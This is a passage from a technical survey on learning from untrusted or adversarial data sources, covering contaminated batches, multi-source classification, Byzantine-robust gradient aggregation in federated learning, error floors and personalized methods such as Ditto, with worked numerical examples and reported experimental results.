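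The theorem also requires impractically many sources. It needs ε below 1/900 and a number of sources of order (d + n)/ε². With d = n = 100, that is more than 160 million sources even if the constant is 1. A second algorithm handles long lists of outcomes, but its running time grows faster than exponentially in n, and it requires the clean sources to be identical.

### Efficient algorithms

Two groups found faster methods at about the same time. Chen, Li and Moitra, in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), gave a family of algorithms with an error of order

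δ + ε^(1−1/t) √(t/n),

where t is any whole number from 4 upwards. They use sum-of-squares programming, which replaces an intractable search with a convex problem whose size grows with t. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the contamination term is 0.036 at t = 4, compared with the ideal 0.01. A larger t helps when ε is very small, but the number of sources and the running time are powers of d, with exponents that grow with t.

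*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) used filtering instead. In a clean source, the share of samples that fall in a set S has variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/n, where p(S) is the probability of S and n is the number of samples per source. The filter finds a set whose shares vary across sources much more than this, and removes the sources with extreme shares. Unlike the gradient filter, it needs no separate estimate of the expected variance, because the variance follows from p(S).

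The hard part is finding the set with the largest excess among 2^d candidates. Jain and Orlitsky use a known polynomial-time approximation for a matrix quantity called the cut norm to find a set whose excess is within a constant factor of the largest. The contamination error is then of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n), or 0.015 in the example. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the method needs about d/ε² sources, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for the same accuracy and also requires that the result reveal little about any one person's batch.

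Fewer sources are enough when the distribution has a regular shape, such as a single peak. Chen, Li and Moitra showed that the number of sources then needs to grow only as a power of log d. In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), Jain and Orlitsky extended their approach to some continuous distributions and to classification.

### Bad samples inside good sources

Most real sources contain both good and bad data. A hospital's records, for example, may be sound apart from a few typing errors. Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2026) study high-dimensional mean estimation when some batches are wholly corrupt and the good batches also contain some corrupted samples. According to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, they also allow the good batches to have shifted means. They assume only that the data have a finite covariance matrix, so the clean samples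 may occasionally include extreme values that would be vanishingly rare under a Gaussian.

A simple example shows how these weaker assumptions can increase the error. Suppose a measurement is usually 0 but equals 32 once in 1,000 samples, which gives it a variance of about 1 and a mean of 0.032. With 100 samples per source, the large value appears in only about 38 of 400 sources. An adversary who can rewrite 40 sources can often remove every large value, making the mean appear to be 0. The resulting error is of order √(ε/n), compared with ε/√n for Gaussian data.

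Corrupted samples inside the good sources do more damage. If a measurement is 10 in one of every 100 samples and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.1. An adversary who changes 1% of the samples in every source can remove most of the 10s and bring the mean close to 0. When a fraction α of each source's samples is corrupt, the error is of order √α, and adding sources or samples per source does not reduce it. Grouping by source is useful only when many sources are entirely clean.

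### Classifiers from untrusted sources

The same difference appears in classification. Suppose an adversary can change a fraction α of the samples in a single dataset. If some type of input makes up a fraction 2α of the data, the adversary can flip half of its labels. The learner then sees equal numbers of both labels for that type and has to guess. With α = 0.1, a wrong guess misclassifies 20% of inputs, however large the dataset is.

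Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that corrupting a fixed fraction of sources is different. If fewer than half of the sources are bad and the clean ones all have the same distribution, the error can approach that of the best available classifier as n grows. Their method has three steps:

1. For every pair of sources, find the largest difference between the error rates that any one classifier has on the two datasets. This is the discrepancy between the sources.
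2. Keep each source whose discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold.
3. Merge the data from the sources kept and train a classifier in the usual way.

A bad source that passes the test must be close to at least one clean source, because the bad sources are in the minority. Every classifier therefore has nearly the same error rate on the bad source's data as on clean data, so including that data does little harm. The test's threshold depends on n but not on ε.

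The method has to keep track of which source each sample came from. Suppose that 40 of 400 sources send only one type of input, always with the wrong label, and this input makes up 11% of the clean data. After the data is merged, right and wrong labels for this input are equally common. When the sources are kept separate, it is easy to see that 360 of them give the right label. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that any method that merges all the data first can have an error above ε/(8(1 − ε)), whatever n is. For ε = 0.1, this is 1.4%.

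Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, it is about the number of coefficients. Up to logarithms, the excess error, which is the error above that of the best classifier in the class, is at most of order

√(d/((1 − ε)mn)) + ε√(d/n).

With n = 10,000, d = 100, m = 400 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.015, compared with 0.1 for one source. The theorem's constants are moderate, and with many sources its bound improves on the corresponding single-source bound when ε is below about one third. If the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proved bound depends on ε^(1/4) instead of ε. Konstantinov and colleagues think the weaker dependence comes from their proof technique. They do not consider computing time, and finding the discrepancy requires searching over all classifiers in the class.

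This method scores sources and discards the worst, and its contamination term has the same factor of √d as in other methods of this type. Konstantinov and colleagues' lower bound for the contamination term is only of order ε/n. It comes from inputs that few sources contain. With 100 samples per source, a type of input with probability 0.001 appears in about 34 of 360 clean sources. If 34 of the 40 bad sources show it equally often with the opposite label, the learner cannot tell which group is clean. Adding sources in the same proportions doesn't help, so the error can't approach zero while n and ε are fixed.

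With noisy labels, the coin example gives a larger lower bound on the error. Suppose there is only one type of input, and its label is positive with probability 0.493 or 0.507. With 10% of the sources bad and 100 samples from each source, no method can reliably tell these cases apart, and the wrong choice gives an excess error of 0.014. The contamination error is therefore at least of order ε/√n in general, so the method's upper bound can be too large by a factor of at most about √d.

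### Users with different inputs

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies a setting where truthful users can have completely different inputs, as speakers with different accents do, and share only the rule that gives the correct label. The learner can ask any user for more samples and must give every truthful user an accurate classifier. Qiao measures the overhead, which is the total number of samples divided by the number needed to learn for one user.

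Learning for each of m users separately has an overhead of about m. Earlier work by Blum and colleagues had reduced this to about log m when all users are truthful. Qiao proves that when a fraction ε may be adversarial, the overhead is of order

εm + log m,

provided that m is at most a constant times d. For 400 users of whom 40 are bad, this is 46, compared with 400 for separate learning.

In each round, the algorithm draws samples from all remaining users and searches for a single classifier that perfectly fits the labels of at least 90% of these users. That classifier will be accurate for at least half of the remaining users. The algorithm tests it on fresh samples from each user, assigns it to those for whom it works, and removes them from later rounds. Once the bad users could make up more than a tenth of those who remain, the algorithm learns a separate classifier for each remaining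 user.

This last rule greatly changes the constants. The table shows the algorithm for 400 users, assuming that exactly half leave in each round.

| Bad users | εm + log m | Joint rounds | Users left to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 40 | 46 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 106 | 0 | 400 |

With 40 bad users, the algorithm may save only about half the samples. With four, it saves most of them.

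The term εm is unavoidable. Suppose only one truthful user has a difficult problem and the other truthful users see only a trivial input. Each bad user can imitate that user, using labels from a rule chosen at random. The learner can't tell which of these users is truthful, so it has to solve εm + 1 unrelated problems.

Each user also needs a separate classifier. Suppose user 1 always labels a certain input positive and user 2 always labels it negative. One of them is lying, but it is impossible to tell which from the data. A shared classifier must be wrong for one of them, possibly the truthful one. With separate classifiers, each user gets the label they sent, so the truthful user gets the correct label.

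The search for a consistent group takes exponential time. It is at least as hard as finding a large set of mutually connected points in a network, a standard intractable problem. Qiao conjectures that if the number of bad users grows as a power of m, any efficient algorithm will lose nearly all the savings.

### Honest sources that differ in how much they reveal

Sharing can fail even when nobody lies and the same classifier is best for every task. In Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, the sources differ only in how much they reveal about that classifier. A source has transfer exponent ρ for a target task if every classifier h in the class satisfies

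excess error of h on the target ≤ C × (excess error of h on the source)^(1/ρ)

for a constant C. If ρ is 1, a classifier that does well on the source does about as well on the target. If ρ is 2, an excess error of 0.0001 on the source guarantees only 0.01 on the target, and 10,000 source samples are worth about 100 target samples. This can happen when the source has few inputs near the boundary between the classes.

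The excess error also depends on label noise, which Hanneke and Kpotufe describe with a number β between 0 and 1. A higher β means less noise. With n samples from the target alone, the excess error is of order n^(−1/(2−β)), which ranges from 1/√n at β = 0 to 1/n at β = 1.

Now suppose an oracle ranks the sources from the smallest ρ to the largest. Up to logarithms, the best possible error is

(tn)^(−1/((2−β)ρ̄_t)),

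where ρ̄_t is the average exponent of the first t sources and t is chosen to make the expression as small as possible. For example, let β = 0.5 and take 400 sources with 100 samples each, of which 20 have ρ = 1 and 380 have ρ = 3. Pooling the best 20 gives an error of 0.006. For all 400 sources, the formula gives 0.09, which is worse than the 0.05 from 100 target samples alone. The best set of sources can also differ between targets, since one task may reveal a lot about another while learning little from it.

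Knowing the ranking is enough to reach the oracle rate, even without knowing β or the exponents. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure does this by pooling the first t sources for every t and, each time, ruling out the classifiers that fit the pooled data significantly worse than the best one. It returns any classifier that is never ruled out.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, without the ranking, no method can guarantee a better rate than the target's own samples provide if β is below 1, n is below 2/β − 1 and there are enough sources. With the ranking, the error can be as small as desired.

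The proof needs only two inputs, one of which has an unknown correct label. A few informative sources send this input n times, always with the correct label. A much larger number of noisy sources rarely send it, and their labels are only slightly better than random. But by chance, some noisy sources will send it n times with identical labels, so they look just like informative sources.

Suppose there are 10 informative sources, and chance produces about 10,000 lookalikes, roughly half with each label. The difference between the two halves varies by about √10,000 = 100, so the 10 informative sources don't visibly change the totals. Pooling all the data doesn't help either, because the noisy sources' bias toward the correct label is too slight to detect even in their combined data.

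The limit on n is severe, since the theorem covers at most two samples per source at β = 0.5 and covers n = 100 only when β is below about 0.02. Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether one could rank the sources from their data with more samples per source.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that more samples do not suffice if the number of sources is also large enough. For any n and any β strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a collection of at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources for which no method without extra information reaches the oracle rate. At β = 0.5, this means 10 billion sources for n = 10 and 10²⁰⁰ for n = 100. The result settles the theoretical question but does not rule out adaptive methods for collections of realistic size. They leave open what happens when the number of sources grows only as a fixed power of n.

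In their construction, pooling is nearly the best any adaptive method can do, but they also give an example where it fails badly. One source has labels that clearly favour the correct answer, and all the others have labels from a fair coin. Pooling obscures the useful labels with random ones, and the error does not shrink if the number of sources grows in proportion to n. A better method returns a classifier that no source's data rule out. The coin-flip data rule out nothing, so the choice depends only on the useful source, and the error is of order 1/n.

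### How the parametric results avoid this obstacle

ARMUL and the filter adapt to unknown relations between tasks, but under different conditions from those in these theorems. One difference is that both methods' guarantees require most tasks to be clean and close to a common centre, while informative sources are a tiny minority in the theorems' hard constructions. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that pooling does well when a fixed fraction of all the samples comes from informative sources.

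Most of the parametric theorems also assume local strong convexity, which makes every clean task's data informative about all its parameters. The noisy sources violate this condition because their data almost never include the input that matters. Kim's regression method doesn't need this condition, but its guaranteed gain can disappear when the tasks' covariates vary in very different directions.

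Noise levels also matter. In the running example, all samples have unit noise, so the sample means of any two tasks are equally reliable. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's construction, some sources have perfect labels and others nearly random labels, and n is too small for a learner to tell which are which.

Finally, the parametric results use a less demanding standard of comparison. Suppose 80 of the 400 Gaussian tasks share one mean and the other 320 share another, 0.3 away. An oracle that pooled only the 80 would estimate their mean with an error of 0.11. ARMUL with λ = 1.5 merges nearly all 400 tasks, which gives the 80 an error of about 0.25. This is still much lower than the error of 1.0 they would have if estimated separately. It is also consistent with ARMUL's error bound, which does not guarantee that the method finds the best group of tasks to pool with each task.

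## Malicious participants in federated and neural-network training

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends out the current parameters θ, every participant returns the gradient of its loss on its own data, and the server combines the gradients to update θ. A fraction ε of the m participants may be malicious. Malicious participants can send anything, collude, and know what the honest participants are sending.

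A contaminated dataset stays the same throughout fitting, so all its gradients come from one loss function. ARMUL's error bound depends on this because the bound treats each bad task as a fixed convex term in the objective. A malicious participant can instead send a new false gradient every round, chosen in response to the current model. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks whose bias is too small to notice in any one round but builds up until training fails.

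Filtering can still help because it works on gradients, and Tian and colleagues note that their algorithm also applies here. But for a network with a million parameters, filtering would need covariance matrices with 10¹² entries, so federated systems mostly use simpler rules.

### Rules for combining gradients

Suppose five participants send gradients for a model with two parameters. The four honest gradients are (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.1, 2.1), with an average of (1.03, 2.03). The fifth participant sends (−10, 20). The plain average of all five becomes (−1.18, 5.62), which reverses the step in the first parameter.

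| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each coordinate separately | (1.00, 2.10) |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest | (0.97, 2.10) |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients | (1.01, 2.06) |
| Krum | Picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours | (1.00, 2.00) |

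Krum picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours, where q is the assumed number of malicious participants. Here it uses two neighbours and picks (1.0, 2.0), which has a score of 0.10. A fifth rule, centred clipping, starts from a guess at the answer. It caps the length of each gradient's difference from the guess at a set radius, then moves the guess by the average of the capped differences. ARMUL limits each task's influence on its centre with the same kind of cap.

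These rules work well when honest gradients are alike, but their output can be far from the average when they differ. If 201 honest participants have a gradient of 1 and 200 have a gradient of −1, the average is almost 0, yet the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. The trimmed mean stays near 0 in this case, but it can exclude a distinctive minority. If 40 of 400 honest participants differ from the rest by 10 in one coordinate, trimming a tenth of the values at each end removes all 40. That would suit the other 360 if each wanted its own model, but federated learning usually aims for one model with the lowest average loss over all honest participants, and trimming leaves out the 40.

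Karimireddy and colleagues measured the damage on handwritten digits. In one test, 20 honest participants held different data, and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, 5 of 25 participants were malicious and copied the gradients of one honest participant, which made them indistinguishable from that participant. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Rule | No malicious participants | Same, with bucketing | 5 of 25 malicious | Same, with bucketing |
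|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When all participants drew their data from the same distribution, every rule scored at least 97.7% without malicious participants and at least 90.4% with them. When participants had different data and none were malicious, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. The plain average did best under the copying attack because copied gradients are of ordinary size, but it gives no protection against very large ones. Centred clipping did nearly as well, but its radius has to suit how much honest participants' gradients differ.

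Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server puts the gradients into random groups of s, averages each group, and applies one of the rules to the averages. In the example with gradients of 1 and −1, groups of two average 0 about half the time, so the median is usually 0. However, one malicious gradient contaminates its whole group's average. With 40 malicious participants out of 400, groups of two leave up to 20% of the averages contaminated, and groups of five leave up to half, which is too many for any rule.

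*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random grouping can also fail to make the averages more alike in some rounds, which is when attackers can do the most damage. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each gradient with the average of the (1 − ε)m gradients closest to it before applying an aggregation rule.

Participants can also send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. This reduces the random noise in which attackers can hide, but not the lasting differences between honest participants, which remain a practical problem. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) finds that none of Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean is dependable across the conditions that a network of small devices would face.

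### The error floor

A better rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Let G² be an upper bound, at every θ, on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there are problems on which the final model's squared gradient is at least of order εG², no matter how many rounds are run. If the losses have curvature μ, the average honest loss exceeds its minimum by at least order εG²/μ.

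The reason, as for the √ε h term in the lower bound for filtering, is that the server cannot tell an attacker's gradient from that of an honest participant with rare data. For Gaussian means, honest gradients differ by exactly as much as the true means do, so G equals h and the two floors match.

Robust aggregation with momentum achieves a matching upper bound, even when the losses are not convex. The squared gradient norm, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order εG² plus terms that vanish as T grows.

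The exception is when one set of parameters fits every honest participant's data perfectly. All honest gradients vanish at that point, so false gradients stand out more as training approaches it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error then goes to zero if the differences among honest gradients shrink fast enough relative to the average gradient. They argue that large neural networks typically satisfy this condition. No network, however large, can satisfy it when honest participants give conflicting labels to the same input.

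### When the malicious fraction is too large

A fixed limit G² on honest differences is unrealistic even for least squares. Suppose one participant has the loss θ²/2 and another has a constant loss. Their gradients are θ and 0, and the gap grows without limit as θ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the differences grow with the average gradient:

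average of ‖g_j − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where g_j is an honest participant's gradient and ḡ is the honest average. In the example, ḡ is θ/2 and the left side is θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

ε < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is called the breakdown point. Below it, the excess loss can still be as large as G²/(8μ) times ε/(1 − (2 + B²)ε). The table shows how both change with B².

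| B² | Breakdown point | Multiplier of G²/(8μ) at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 10% | No limit |

The proof uses participants whose losses have different curvatures. Suppose 320 of the 400 have almost flat losses, so they barely affect which model is best. Another 40 have sharply curved losses with a minimum at 0, and the last 40 have equally curved losses with a minimum at a distant point z. One of these two groups of 40 is malicious. The best model for the honest participants is near 0 if the group at z is malicious and near z if the group at 0 is, but the server receives the same gradients either way. ARMUL's condition on the fraction of bad tasks also becomes stricter when curvatures vary, for a similar reason.

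Allouah and colleagues prove a matching upper bound by giving each rule a robustness coefficient c. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most c times the average squared spread of the honest gradients. The smallest possible c is ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1. For the trimmed mean, c is proportional to ε when ε is safely below one half. For the coordinate-wise median, c does not shrink with ε unless the server applies nearest-neighbour mixing first. If cB² is below 1, gradient descent with such a rule reaches an average squared gradient of cG²/(1 − cB²), plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. With mixing, the known rules match the lower bound on the error up to a constant, but their guarantees stop at a malicious fraction below the breakdown point.

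In a test with logistic regression on handwritten digits, each of 10 honest participants had images of only one digit. The trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each combined with mixing, all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2.

In some linear regressions, larger batches can reduce B. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculate the differences between honest gradients directly from a linear regression model. They find that B² is proportional to 1/n when each participant draws n new samples every round. With large enough batches, the condition cB² < 1 holds for any malicious minority and any rule with a fixed c. This does not contradict the breakdown result, because they assume that every honest participant's covariates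 are uncorrelated and have unit variance. All honest losses then have the same curvature, which excludes the flat and curved losses in the proof above. Larger batches do not remove the error floor caused by differences in the true parameters.

### Ditto

If no single model suits every honest participant, each can keep a personal one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let the participants train a shared model w as usual, while each participant also minimises

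f_j(v_j) + (λ/2)‖v_j − w‖²

to get its own model v_j. As in ARMUL, a larger λ means more sharing. In each round, a participant computes an update to w for the server and then takes a few gradient steps on v_j, which never leaves the device. Attackers can therefore reach a personal model only through w.

Because Ditto's penalty is squared, it does not cap how far malicious participants can move a personal model, whereas ARMUL's penalty would. Ditto therefore needs a small λ, a robust rule for w, or both.

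Li and colleagues find the best λ for one-dimensional means. Suppose the honest means vary around a common value with standard deviation τ, the malicious ones vary around the same value with a larger standard deviation τ_a, and the noise has unit variance. For large m, the best value is about

λ* = (1/n) / [τ² + (ε/m)(τ_a² − τ²)].

With m = 400, n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the best λ is 1.0 when nobody is malicious. If 40 participants are malicious and τ_a is 10, the best λ falls to 0.29, and the weight on the shared model, λ/(1 + λ), falls from 50% to 22%. At the best λ, Ditto gives the most accurate estimate that any method could in this setting, and the most even errors across participants. However, the attack is mild, because the malicious means fall on both sides of the common value and largely cancel.

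The experiments used neural networks to classify images of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and handwritten characters grouped by writer (FEMNIST). The table shows the average percentage of test images classified correctly on honest devices.

| Data and attack | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, no attack | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Clothing, 50% with false labels | 85.5 | 87.6 | 93.7 |
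| Clothing, 80% with false labels | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| Clothing, 50% sending enlarged updates | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| Characters, no attack | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| Characters, 50% with false labels | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Characters, 80% with false labels | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Characters, 20% sending enlarged updates | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto beat training each device's model separately in most cases, even when 80% of devices had false labels. Those labels were random, so they did not push the model consistently towards any one wrong answer. Under the strongest attack with enlarged updates, Ditto did slightly worse than separate training. Limiting the size of each update before averaging raised Ditto's accuracy on characters from 69.5% to 81.3% when 10% of devices sent enlarged updates, but only from 65.0% to 67.2% when 20% did.

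One part of the design favours Ditto. Each device used its own validation data to choose λ, but chose from a range of smaller values when the attack was strong. Li and colleagues assumed that devices could tell when an attack was strong, which a real participant may not know.

### Choosing how much to collaborate

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study a weighted average of local and shared training. Each participant minimises (1 − λ) times its own loss plus λ times the average loss of the honest participants, which it estimates with a robust rule. The weight λ ranges from 0 (training alone) to 1 (full collaboration).

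For estimating a mean, let s² = d/n be the squared single-task error, a_j the distance of participant j's true mean from the honest average, and h the root-mean-square of these distances. With many participants, the weight that minimises the proved error bound is

λ* = s² / [(1 + c)s² + a_j² + ch²],

where c is the robustness coefficient. The next table uses d = 100, the best possible c, and a participant of typical distance, so that a_j = h.

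| Bad fraction | n = 100, h = 0 | n = 100, h = 0.3 | n = 100, h = 1 | n = 10,000, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

More local data lowers the best weight, because the participant's own estimate improves while its distance from the others stays the same. Up to a constant factor, the bound at the best weight is 1 − λ* times the squared single-task error. With ε = 0.1, n = 100 and h = 0.3, this gives an error of about 0.43, compared with 1.0 for training alone.

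Full collaboration has no such protection. Its squared error bound is cs² + a_j² + ch². At ε = 0.1, this bound exceeds s² once h is above about 0.88 times the single-task error. If more than a third of the participants are malicious, c is above 1, and full collaboration has a worse bound than training alone even when all honest participants have the same mean.

This is too pessimistic for Gaussian data because the coefficient c allows for any pattern of differences between honest gradients, including patterns that random sampling noise would almost never produce. At ε = 0.1 and h = 0, the bound is √0.125 ≈ 0.35 for full collaboration, 0.15 for ARMUL, and 0.08 for filtering.

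The formula still predicted the results of a simulation well. The simulation had 600 participants, 150 of them malicious, with 20 samples each, a noise standard deviation of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 between the true means. The formula gives a weight of 0.49, which should give about half the squared error of training alone. Allouah and colleagues found a 50% reduction at the best weight, but they chose that weight by looking at the errors afterwards, which a participant cannot do.

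In classification, a participant can be better off not collaborating at all. Let d be the complexity of the class of classifiers, similar to the VC dimension, and let Φ measure how differently a classifier can perform on the participant's data and on the average honest data. Without constants and logarithms, the best weight is

λ* = (√(d/n) − Φ) / (εG²),

cut off at 0 and 1. With d = 100, n = 10,000, Φ = 0.05, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.5. Doubling the malicious fraction halves it to 0.25. With 40,000 samples it is 0, because the participant's own data are then as informative as the shared model could be.

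Allouah and colleagues also trained a neural network on handwritten digits with 20 participants. When local data were scarce and three or six participants were malicious, an intermediate weight worked best. With nine malicious participants, the network trained with full collaboration classified fewer than half of the test images correctly. Their algorithm needs a lot of computation because every participant runs its own training procedure and requests gradients from all the others. With 400 participants, each round takes about 160,000 gradients instead of 400.

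### Shared layers with personal final layers

Participants can also share all of a neural network except its last layer, or head, which each keeps private. This is the neural-network version of a shared subspace. Le and Moothedath (2025), in *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning*, trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on FEMNIST. Each participant had images from only a few classes. In each round, the selected participants trained their heads for ten passes through the data and the shared layers for one, and the server combined their copies of the shared layers. Malicious participants added random noise to their copies.

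The table gives average accuracy in percent. The column for guessing assumes that a participant's classes are equally common.

| Data | Guessing among own classes | Attack, plain average | Attack, geometric median | Attack, Krum | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes each, 20 of 100 malicious | 50 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes each, 20 of 100 malicious | 20 | 32.7 | 58.6 | 61.8 | 80.2 |
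| CIFAR-10, 2 classes each, 100 of 1,000 malicious | 50 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| FEMNIST, 3 classes each, 50 of 150 malicious | 33 | 35.3 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 76.6 |

Personal heads gave little protection by themselves. With plain averaging, accuracy in two of the four settings was barely better than guessing. Replacing averaging with a robust rule recovered much of the lost accuracy, but on FEMNIST with a third of the participants malicious, accuracy stayed more than 20 points below its level without an attack. Random noise is also a fairly crude attack. Le and Moothedath compared their method with training alone only in a test with ten new participants. Those participants did better with the robustly trained shared layers than by training a whole network themselves.

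Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, explain why separate heads can help against more careful attacks. Suppose one set of shared layers can fit every honest participant once each has its own head. Then, after the heads are fitted, honest participants nearly agree on how to change the shared layers, which removes most of the differences among them that attackers could exploit. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data per participant, rather than levelling off above zero as it does with a single model.

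Their experiments had 50 honest and 5 malicious participants in each round, and combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum or the trimmed mean. Under an attack that copied an honest participant, personal heads with Krum reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.4% for one shared model. On FEMNIST the figures were 92.4% and 70.3%. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap is probably not due to the attack, because each participant had only two classes, so a personal head had an easier problem than a model for all ten. Le and Moothedath found a similar gap, 87.7% to 40.1%, without malicious participants.

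The difference was smaller on exam scores from 139 schools. With 20 honest and 5 malicious schools per round, personal heads had a mean squared error of about 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for a shared model. Predicting each school's average score gave an error of 0.88, but this is a weaker baseline than fitting a separate regression for each school.

### Which theorems apply to neural networks

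The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, which excludes it from several of these guarantees.

| Method | Losses covered | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation for one shared model | Smooth, convex or not | A small average gradient, down to the error floor |
| Ditto | Smooth and strongly convex | Personal models converge as fast as the shared one |
| Weighted local and shared training | Smooth and strongly convex | A limit on each honest participant's expected loss |
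| Shared layers with personal heads | Squared loss with smooth non-linear layers, starting near the true parameters | Small prediction error, with no lasting floor |

The lower bounds use quadratic losses, so they apply to any class of problems that includes those losses. The upper bound for a shared model covers non-convex losses, but it bounds only the gradient of the average loss, not the error of any individual participant. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped making progress, and the model could still be poor. Allouah and colleagues also bound the excess loss under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that the average loss is nearly flat only where its value is close to the minimum.

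"Smooth" here means that the gradient cannot change abruptly. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, do not strictly satisfy this, and Le and Moothedath trained such a network. The theorem for personal heads also requires that every small change to the true shared layers alters some honest participant's predictions. ReLU networks fail this condition too, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every prediction unchanged.
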